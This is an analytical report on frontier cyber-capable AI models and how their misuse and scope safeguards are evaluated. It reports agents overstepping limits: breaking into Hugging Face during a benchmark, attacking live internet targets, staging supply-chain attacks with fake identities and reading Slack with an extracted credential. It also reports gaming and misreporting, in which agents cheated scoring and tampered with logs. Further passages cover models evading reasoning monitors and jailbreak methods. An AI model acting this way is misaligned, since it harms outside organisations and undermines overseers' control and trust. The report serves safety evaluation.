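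The ledger probably understates the benefit. Anthropic updates it only occasionally, and VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed. The ledger also contains far fewer findings than Reuters' total, so it must leave out much of what the partners found. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it without Anthropic recording the result.

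Even so, the gap is too large to be explained by poor bookkeeping. Finding possible flaws has become much faster than confirming and repairing them. By October 8, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed about 6,000 of them. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything, which left much of the checking to people who are often volunteers.

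Some of those reports have been poor. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, he judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and was undecided on nine. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are genuine. Stenberg's results suggest that the rate is lower for some software, though one project cannot disprove the overall figure.

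VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. Garrity treats this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that maintainers fixed many of the flaws before attackers learned about them, which is the project's goal.

Anthropic accepts that finding vulnerabilities is not enough. When it launched a free scanning service for open-source projects in October, it wrote that Glasswing had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

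The benefit seems greatest when the people who find flaws work closely with people who have the time and authority to fix them. In an early campaign with GPT-6 Cyber, researchers found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. Mozilla had released fixes for many of them by the time OpenAI announced the model. If such results are typical of well-staffed software makers, those companies have a particularly strong claim to permissive access. AI developers could get more protection from the same number of approved users by prioritising those who can fix what they find.

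## How is a cyber model kept to authorised targets?

Identity checks and other vetting make it less likely that a user means harm, but an honest user's model can still attack the wrong system. Suppose a company hires a security firm to test its website, and the firm tells a permissive model to find a way in. The site is well defended, so after several hours the model breaks into another company, which stores the site's backups and never agreed to a test.

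The scope of a security test is the set of systems the testers are authorised to attack, and attacking any other system is a scope violation. Misuse filters are poorly suited to preventing scope violations, because the same commands may be legitimate against one server and illegal against another.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. They were trying to do well on ExploitGym, a benchmark for building exploits. OpenAI (2026) reported that the test environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they found a way to get it.

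Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR (2026) described a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents in separate, isolated sandboxes used the board between July 7 and 13. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept cheated answers, and also tried to tamper with logs.

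According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI deactivated it after the incident. Based on later tests, the company believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack.

That is less reassuring for cyber variants than for public models. OpenAI loosens some safeguards for approved testers. If those include the ones that would have stopped the agents, a tester using a permissive variant would have had less protection against a similar accident than an ordinary user.

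Models other than the prototype have shown the same problem. In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran routine cyber tests on simulated networks. Willison quoted its finding that AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts, sometimes against real people and organisations. OpenAI said two of the 19 cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of a real open-source project in an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that the target relies on.

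AISI's agents did not succeed, and the institute knew of no harm. But Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), which covered incidents at two testing organisations, reported that models had sometimes compromised outside systems.

### Isolation, training and monitoring

The most direct protection is to cut the model off from everything except its authorised targets. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and network controls. Isolation is harder to use in real security work, because a model testing a live website must be able to reach it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers believe better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

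OpenAI relies mainly on training. When it announced GPT-6 Cyber in November, it said it had trained the model to look for exploitable flaws and confirm them without going beyond the targets a researcher has authorised. GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra, so it builds on Astra's training. For Astra, OpenAI changed the mix of data used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and used many varied examples to teach the model how to apply its rules of behaviour. It also graded the model's work more carefully during reinforcement learning and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions.

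A careless scoring system can train a model to break the rules. If the system checks only whether the answer is right, a model that steals the answer gets the same reward as one that solves the problem, and often for less work.

OpenAI also monitors Astra-class models while they work. Its classifiers check a model's reasoning and actions and can stop the model if they detect unauthorised behaviour. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues. In software that uses OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

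OpenAI considers monitoring an extra layer of protection, not a substitute for a model that behaves well. Astra is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and it sometimes evaded monitors when testers told it to. Break-ins are easier to detect than subtle sabotage because the actions themselves are incriminating. In one set of tests, monitors with access to both reasoning and actions caught every successful attack by Astra and GPT-6 Sol on a planted target. To protect a real system, however, a monitor would have to act before the attack succeeded.

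### The ExploitGym Honeypot test

After the incident, OpenAI developed a test called ExploitGym Honeypot to measure how well models stay in scope. Each ExploitGym task hides a piece of text, called a flag, that the model is supposed to obtain by exploiting a particular target. For some of the hardest tasks, OpenAI planted a second flag in nearby infrastructure outside the assignment, such as an internal server that distributes software packages. Stealing the second flag takes about as much effort as solving one of ExploitGym's easier tasks.

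A model that keeps failing at its assigned problem has an incentive to attack an easier system planted nearby. OpenAI expects a well-behaved model to leave that system alone, however many times its legitimate attempts fail and even if nothing explicitly forbids the attack.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reported the results for the two most recent cyber variants. The instructions in the table are safety instructions the model receives when deployed.

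| Model | Deployment safety instructions | Runs with a scope violation |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No | 5.51% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No | 0.07% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Yes | None observed |

Without the instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber went beyond its authorised targets in about one run in 18, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in about one in 1,430. The improvement is particularly encouraging because GPT-6 Cyber is the more capable model, so it could probably have broken into the planted systems more easily.

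### Why the September figures are not comparable

In September, OpenAI had published other results from a honeypot test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Compared with the November results, these figures seem to show that GPT-5.6-Cyber was ten times better than Sol at staying in scope, even though OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse much less.

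That is possible, since a model can be willing to write exploits and still be careful about where it uses them. But the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. In September OpenAI selected the hardest tasks, where the temptation to cheat was greatest, and reported Sol's result at maximum reasoning effort. Riley described the November test in less detail, as a difficult assignment surrounded by services made easy to compromise. Differences in tasks, reasoning effort or scoring rules could explain much of the gap.

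Even the figures for Sol alone vary. OpenAI gave 56% in a post before Astra's release, 55.4% in the original system card and 59.6% after it slightly updated the test later that month. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quoted 48% from the launch announcement. The figure also depends on whether a violation means an attempted attack or a successful one. In the updated test, Sol attempted an attack in 59.6% of cases and succeeded in 53.0%.

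It is still useful to compare Sol with Astra, and GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-6 Cyber. But the results do not show that GPT-5.6-Cyber was safer than Sol, or that the specialised training raised the violation rate from zero in Astra to 0.07% in GPT-6 Cyber. To test both claims, OpenAI would have to run all four models on the same version of the test.

### How much does a zero prove?

Riley gave the November rates without the number of runs, but OpenAI must have graded at least 1,334. GPT-6 Cyber's rate was 0.07%, so it committed at least one violation, and even one violation in fewer than 1,334 runs would round to 0.08% or more.

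The 95% confidence interval for the true violation rate is about 0.002% to 0.39% if there was one violation in 1,430 runs, or about 0.03% to 0.13% if there were ten in 14,300. Both intervals are far below GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate of 5.51%, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to luck.

The finding of zero violations with deployment instructions is harder to interpret. If the true violation rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the true rate. The table shows this bound for several numbers of runs, along with the chance that a model with a true rate of 0.07% would show no violations.

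| Runs with no violations | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Chance of a perfect score if the true rate is 0.07% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3% | 93% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 70% |
| 1,430 | 0.21% | 37% |
| 4,300 | 0.07% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.1% |

If OpenAI used 1,430 runs, the model could easily have scored zero even if the instructions had no effect. OpenAI would need about 4,300 runs without a violation to show with reasonable confidence that the instructions had reduced the rate below 0.07%. The same calculation applies to Astra's zero in September.

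These bounds also assume that the runs are independent. If the 1,430 runs were ten attempts at each of 143 tasks, and the model always behaved the same way on a given task, they would count as only 143 independent runs, and the upper bound would be about 2.1%.

A low violation rate can still matter when customers use a model heavily. At 0.07%, a team that ran 1,000 jobs would have about a 50% chance of at least one violation. Most real jobs probably do less to invite violations than the honeypot tasks, so their rate may be much lower. But some could invite violations in ways that OpenAI did not test.

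### Does good behaviour carry over?

A test built around a known incident can show that a developer has fixed that particular problem without showing that the model stays within authorised targets in general. For example, a model could learn to leave nearby servers alone during hacking contests and still attack a supplier during a real job.

OpenAI has some evidence against such a narrow explanation. It says it did not build honeypot training environments to target the test or reproduce the incident, which suggests that Astra applied what it learned from other tasks. That statement covers Astra but may not cover the extra training that produced GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also created two other tests after it finished training Astra. In one, an automated reviewer blocked an action by the model. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the model met a barrier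 such as an access-denied message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra.

Astra improved in both tests. It never touched the honeypot, but it failed 19% of the time in the other test. The barriers in that test were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI ran it without the safeguards that might have stopped the model. Even so, the result shows that a perfect honeypot score is weak evidence that a model will respect other restrictions.

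OpenAI also simulated how Astra would behave in 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

AISI's test of Astra is the strongest evidence that good behaviour on the honeypot may not carry over. The institute gave Astra difficult simulated cyber challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and turned off the classifiers meant to block unsanctioned activity. When the instructions did not specify whether the internet was in scope, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. For example, it created fake identities and made legitimate contributions to an open-source project to build trust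 before submitting malicious code.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra carried out these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the reverse of their ranking in OpenAI's honeypot test. Astra may have learned not to attack infrastructure next to its assigned target, but not learned to avoid longer, less direct attacks through someone else's software. Greater skill may also make such an attack a more worthwhile option for the model.

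The number of runs with violations fell sharply, to 2 in 500 (0.4%), when AISI explicitly ruled out internet access. This is better evidence that clear instructions help than GPT-6 Cyber's drop from 0.07% to zero, because the change is much too large to be chance. Customers therefore have good reason to state which systems are out of bounds as well as which one to attack.

But in a subset of runs especially likely to lead to violations, Astra considered every time whether it was staying in scope, and often went ahead anyway. It frequently asked the user for permission, but sometimes continued after receiving only an automated reply. A customer who leaves an agent working overnight should therefore make sure that it cannot treat an automated reply as approval.

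Astra also often suspected that AISI's environment was simulated. If it attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the 12% figure overstates the danger to real systems. But AISI noted that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of scope. The honeypot results are also uncertain, because a model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than it would on a real job.

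Neither test recreates how agents worked together in July. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 0.07% chance of going out of bounds, there would be about a 57% chance that at least one did, and it could then share its method with the others. Astra also did better than Sol in a separate test, in which OpenAI gave each model access to a simulated message board containing instructions to misbehave. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, while Astra communicated on the board in 27% but never followed them. GPT-6 Sol, from the same generation as Astra, followed them in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, even though it had also left the honeypot alone.

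## What if the general-purpose model is as capable as the specialist?

GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had released to the public two months earlier. OpenAI rates both as Critical. In April the company had expected versions of its existing safeguards to suffice for stronger general-purpose models, and had reserved tighter controls for models trained to be permissive on cyber work. Astra is the best test of that forecast so far because, on at least one evaluation, it writes exploits better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had restricted to approved customers.

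### The specialist ships while the general model waits

On August 6, 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights.

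Three days after that announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, while Astra, the general-purpose model, had to wait. This order follows from the Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to a model's capability, whether or not the model is specialised. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered nearly every advanced request, but OpenAI had rated it High and was giving it only to vetted users. Astra might be able to do things that no released model could, and its safeguards weren't ready.

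OpenAI also held back some large reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher standards for the safety and security of their training environment. It restarted the largest run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release".

OpenAI released Astra two days later, four weeks after the first warning. Organisations in the Daybreak programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

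### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the V8 engine into exploits, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. The score is weaker evidence of Astra's ability because some of the flaws were probably in its training data. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that to run its own code.

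OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39% on this version. Some of the fall may come from the scoring, since ExploitBench counts the best of five attempts at each flaw and gives partial credit, whereas OpenAI reported the newer results as rates of full code execution. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

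Other tests were less exposed to this problem. In SRE-Bench, a model must work out what compiled programs do, using 262 files made from 19 privately written programs. Given four attempts at each file, Astra solved 99.2% of them and Sol 68.7%. In another test, OpenAI asked the models to break software similar to the outer layers of its own sandboxes. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. All but one of the flaws they exploited were zero-days.

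The most persuasive evidence came from long trials on real, hardened software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents. They supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. In similar trials, Sol had found promising flaws but never finished an exploit.

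Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, far more than Sol's 34 but still fewer than half.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are rough, since both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When Astra broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, for example, the browser's sandbox was off. Astra was about as good as Sol at avoiding detection, with success rates of 52% and 51%.

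These results are compatible with OpenAI's because the targets and the effort differed, and a model that fails at one hardened target may succeed at another after 41 hours. But they show that the rating required a lot of judgement. One of the two conditions for Critical requires zero-day exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, while OpenAI described complete attacks on a browser and an operating system. The other requires novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets from only a general goal, and the browser trial comes fairly close to that. Rating the model Critical was sensible even if the evidence was not conclusive, because a mistaken High rating could have put the model in public hands with too little protection, which is worse than the delay and inconvenience a mistaken Critical rating would cause.

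### What OpenAI strengthened

OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards against two dangers: people using the model for serious attacks, and the model carrying out such attacks without anyone asking.

OpenAI mostly improved the model itself to guard against misuse. It trained Astra on simulated tasks based on real cyber-related use, to teach it to act safely over long tasks as well as answer safely. It also trained the model against jailbreaks. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. This contrast is exaggerated because attacker models had written the prompts to defeat earlier models.

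OpenAI also trained a second, stricter refusal boundary into Astra and applies it to accounts that seem to pose a higher risk. Under this boundary, Astra refuses most of the dual-use work that it would do for an ordinary user. OpenAI also lets its monitors examine more context for these accounts. This helps address attacks that checking messages one at a time can miss, in which a user splits the attack into steps that each look acceptable and spreads them across several sessions, accounts or tools. Both measures help only after an account has been flagged as risky.

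The ordinary misuse monitors changed less. Astra uses the activation classifiers that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, retrained for the new model. OpenAI reported that its reasoning monitor performed about as well for Astra as it had for GPT-5.5.

The last protection against misuse was to delay access to the most sensitive work. OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity, and planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's tests show how much that tier of access changes what the model will do.

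| Work requested | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks on a client | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

For work of this kind, nearly all the protection comes from safeguards that OpenAI can switch off for one customer. In the completion test of more advanced requests, however, Astra completed only 3.5% even under Daybreak Blue. Without those safeguards, the model will apparently write a demonstration exploit but not help with the most dangerous work. This also helps explain why Sol refused almost everything in the completion test yet did so well on ExploitBench.

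So Astra with Daybreak Blue is already a fairly permissive cyber model, even without specialised training. This is a good reason for OpenAI's later rule that an organisation needs Daybreak Red approval before its users get looser safeguards on Astra.

The protections against unauthorised action were newer. OpenAI encrypted Astra's saved weights, required the model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it, and at first limited its use inside the company. It also extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of the model, but the monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before the monitor reacts. Some software sends each request to Astra separately, and in those cases the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

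Greater capability can also make this kind of monitoring less reliable. When testers told models to write their reasoning under a constraint, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model with that much control could in principle hide its intentions from a monitor that reads its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the fact that Astra is harder to monitor among the most important facts about the launch. OpenAI had found no sign that Astra could conceal complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so the problem may be limited to harmful acts that need little thought.

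### Was the April forecast right?

The forecast was roughly right about two other models. On September 22 OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, rated both High for cybersecurity, and gave them the same set of safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. The company judged existing safeguards to be enough for a new generation of general-purpose models, which is close to what was forecast.

OpenAI's forecast is harder to judge in Astra's case, because OpenAI had said that "versions" of its safeguards would suffice. Astra's protections against misuse fit that description, since they use the same layers as before and OpenAI describes them as building on those for GPT-5.6 Sol. Restrictions on the model's development and live monitoring of its unauthorised actions fit much less well, because the April argument was about misuse by customers. If these also count as versions of the old safeguards,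 it is hard to think of any result that would have proved the forecast wrong.

OpenAI could reply that the extra work doesn't prove the old safeguards would have failed. The framework requires more protection for a Critical model whether or not anyone has broken the existing safeguards, so the delay may only show that the company followed its rules. To find out whether the old safeguards would have failed, OpenAI would have to test a version of Astra with GPT-5.6's safeguards and without the new refusal training, and measure how much dangerous help attackers could get. Its tests of Astra with the new protections don't show this.

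Still, OpenAI clearly did not trust the old safeguards enough to release Astra with them. The forecast was right that a public release would remain possible and that the same basic layers would be useful. But it applied to upcoming models no matter how capable they were, and within four months one of them had apparently exceeded what the existing safeguards were meant to handle. A more careful forecast would have covered general-purpose models only up to the Critical threshold.

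### Comparing Astra with the specialists

OpenAI's ExploitGym scores allow a more direct comparison. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives the figures for the two specialists.

| Model | Type | Cyber rating | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Specialist | High | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose | Critical | 42.4% |
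| GPT-6 Cyber | Specialist | Critical | 48.5% |

Astra scored 10.3 percentage points higher than the older specialist, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and 6.1 points lower than the newer one, GPT-6 Cyber. If OpenAI used all 869 challenges, Astra solved about 90 more than GPT-5.6-Cyber and about 53 fewer than GPT-6 Cyber. On this test, moving to a new generation of general-purpose model more than made up for the lack of specialised training.

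Even the 6.1-point gap may overstate how much skill the specialised training gave GPT-6 Cyber, since some of it could come from GPT-6 Cyber refusing less often. Irregular found Astra and GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable, which also suggests specialisation added only a little skill.

Comparing scores from different months takes more care. OpenAI reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, which is higher than its successor's score, probably because the test changed. The version OpenAI used for Astra keeps the model offline and stops it from installing software during a run, which removes some shortcuts.

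OpenAI's most impressive figures for GPT-6 Cyber are weak evidence of what specialisation adds, because they compare it with a general-purpose model that is a generation older. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same tools, wrote 166. The fivefold increase combines the effects of a better base model, specialised training and fewer refusals, and only a comparison with Astra could separate them.

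A specialist's lead may not last long either. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the next general-purpose models, came out only 12 days after GPT-6 Cyber. If developers keep updating their general-purpose models this often, a specialist could be less capable than the latest public model for much of the time it is in use, and its main advantage for customers could be that it refuses fewer requests.

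### The December test of Astra

The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network so far. The network has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

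The conditions favoured the models. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. An ordinary customer using Astra with its safeguards on could not expect the same result, and a company with an alert security team might notice the intrusion and stop it.

Even so, this strongly supports the Critical rating. Sol attacked the same network and failed every time, so the favourable conditions alone cannot explain Astra's success. The result also adds to Irregular's evidence, because the models had to find their own way through a whole network. Progress had been quick. In April, the month of OpenAI's forecast, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

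The two models that solved Zero Energy are the ones behind OpenAI's public products, not cyber specialists. The safeguards that AISI turned off prevent the public from using the models this way.

### Label, capability or willingness to comply

Whether a model is labelled "specialist" or "general-purpose" is a poor guide to the safeguards it needs. If OpenAI had relied on these labels, it would have protected GPT-5.6-Cyber more heavily than Astra in every respect, including the security of its weights, although Astra is more capable of cyberattacks. Customers can also infer little about a model's behaviour from its label, since GPT-5.5-Cyber refused many requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber would answer.

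The number of working exploits a model produces depends on both its capability and how often it complies. As a rough calculation with OpenAI's figures, suppose a model's share in the completion test is the chance that it complies with a dangerous request, and its ExploitGym score is the chance that the resulting exploit works. Out of 100 requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber would produce about 30 working exploits. Astra under Daybreak Blue would produce one or two, but about 40 if someone found a jailbreak that made it as compliant as GPT-5.6-Cyber.

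The two tests cover different tasks, so these numbers are only illustrative. Every exploit also counts equally in them, though an exploit for a hardened browser could do far more damage than one for an obscure program. But they show why a model that almost always refuses can be the safer of the two while its safeguards work and the more dangerous once they fail.

Some protections should therefore depend on capability alone. Thieves who stole Astra's weights could retrain the model to stop refusing, and refusals can't prevent an attack that the model starts without being asked. Encryption, isolation and monitoring for unauthorised actions make sense for any model as capable as Astra, whether it serves the public or a few security firms.

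Capability is also a good reason to release a model in stages. Google released Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, to cyber defenders first, and OpenAI did the same with Astra. This gives defenders time to find flaws before criminals get the same help, but the head start has to be long enough to fix the flaws as well. Astra's was to be a matter of days, and maintainers had left thousands of the flaws Anthropic had reported unfixed for much longer.

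How readily a model complies with requests should determine who gets access to it. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same rating and similar skill, yet Astra went to paying users within days, while GPT-6 Cyber went at first to "a small number of approved customers" (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). That difference is justified if GPT-6 Cyber answers many requests that Astra would refuse. By the same reasoning, a customer who gets Astra with looser safeguards should face nearly the same checks as one who gets GPT-6 Cyber.

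OpenAI's April statement singled out models that were "explicitly trained" for cyber work and made more permissive, which are two separate properties. The permissiveness was a sound reason to restrict them. The specialised training mattered only as far as it made them more capable, and ordinary progress in general-purpose models can increase capability more. Developers would do better to measure capability and permissiveness for each model and access tier, and to repeat the measurements whenever either could have changed. That would catch changes that a model's label doesn't reflect, such as the June update to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

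## How are misuse safeguards tested, and what do the tests show?

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a cyber jailbreak test, and that four contracted red teams found no serious way around its safeguards. These results do not establish that 91.5% of real attacks would fail, or that no serious jailbreak exists. The meaning of such results depends on how the testers got them, and testers mostly use four methods.

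| Test | What testers do | What the result can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Switch the safeguards off and measure the model's skill | How much harm is possible if the safeguards fail |
| Fixed set of jailbreaks | Send the same prepared prompts to several models | Which models resist known attacks better |
| Adaptive attack | Read each answer and adjust the attack over many turns | How well a model resists someone who keeps trying |
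| End-to-end attack | Try to complete a harmful task against the whole system | Whether attackers with a given amount of skill, access and time can get past every layer |

Capability tests provide a baseline for the other tests, because a jailbreak that gets a model to write exploits matters less if those exploits work badly. Capability tests can also be inaccurate, since a model that cheats may score well without having the skill being tested. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations.

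### Fixed sets of jailbreaks

A fixed test set requires few resources to run and is easy to repeat, so it suits comparisons between models. In February 2026, MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, introduced a standard method for testing single-prompt jailbreaks, arguing that results from improvised tests are hard to defend (MLCommons, 2026).

The best-protected public models do very well on tests of this kind. One of Anthropic's partners sent Claude Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. According to Anthropic, the model complied with none. In November, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reported Scale AI's results on 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. Every closed frontier model tested (one whose developer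 keeps the weights private) broke the rules on fewer than 16% of the prompts, and the two best did so on fewer than 1%.

But developers can also read about public techniques and train against them, so a model may resist all 30 and still fail against a new one.

OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test uses prompts that attacker models generated to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI ran the test on the models without classifiers or other outside protections.

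| Model | Attacks refused | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |

The widths of the intervals suggest that OpenAI used roughly 350 prompts, enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The larger uncertainty is whether these prompts resemble what real attackers will send, and the intervals don't account for that.

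The choice of prompts can greatly change the result. In OpenAI's ordinary test of severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.943 out of 1 for safety. In the jailbreak test, it refused only 10.3% of severe biology requests, while Astra refused 98.2%. Sol's low score is unsurprising given how the attackers wrote the prompts, but it shows that a good score on plain requests is weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

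A model trained against one attacker may also learn to recognise that attacker's style without becoming more robust in general. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in each set from a held-out attacker, one it had not used to generate training data. The published score of 91.5% combines both halves, so even if Astra refused every prompt from the other attackers, it must have refused at least about 83% of those from the held-out attacker. The improvement therefore probably carries over to unfamiliar automated attackers, although OpenAI also chose the held-out attacker, and a skilled person might attack quite differently.

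### Ten attempts instead of one

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. Suppose that Astra has a 91.5% chance of refusing each attempt, regardless of earlier attempts. The chance that it refuses ten in a row is about 41% (0.915^10), so the attacker has about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. On the same assumption, the chance that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses ten in a row is about 0.5%.

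Real attempts are not independent, so the true chance that all ten fail could be much higher or lower than 41%. If 8.5% of prompts always work on Astra and the rest never do, someone who sends the same prompt ten times has a 91.5% chance of failing every time. If the attacker instead learns from each refusal, and the chance of refusal falls by five percentage points per attempt, the chance that all ten fail is about 2%.

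An attacker who finds a working jailbreak can reuse or share it until the developer fixes it. But repeated failures may draw attention to the account, and the developer may ban it before the tenth attempt.

The calculation also covers only one layer of protection. A classifier may still block a harmful answer that the model produces, so 59% is not the chance of getting one from OpenAI's product. Completing an attack also usually takes much more than one harmful answer.

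OpenAI's multi-turn test measures persistence more directly. Attackers read the model's answers and change their strategy, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. Astra did better than both, against held-out attackers quite different from those in its training. This is better evidence than the 91.5% figure, but OpenAI again tested the model alone.

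### Attacks on the whole system

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about 80 years of computing on a single A100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI then tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, the benchmark of known software flaws.

With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly affected the model's skill. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could solve 10.0%. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the figure fell to zero.

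This test is more realistic than counting refusals because the jailbreak has to keep working throughout a task that can take hundreds of steps. But the result of zero applies only to that one jailbreak. OpenAI's very large search had clearly not found every jailbreak, since AISI developed universal ones for GPT-5.6, often in only hours. Some of these worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's skill intact.

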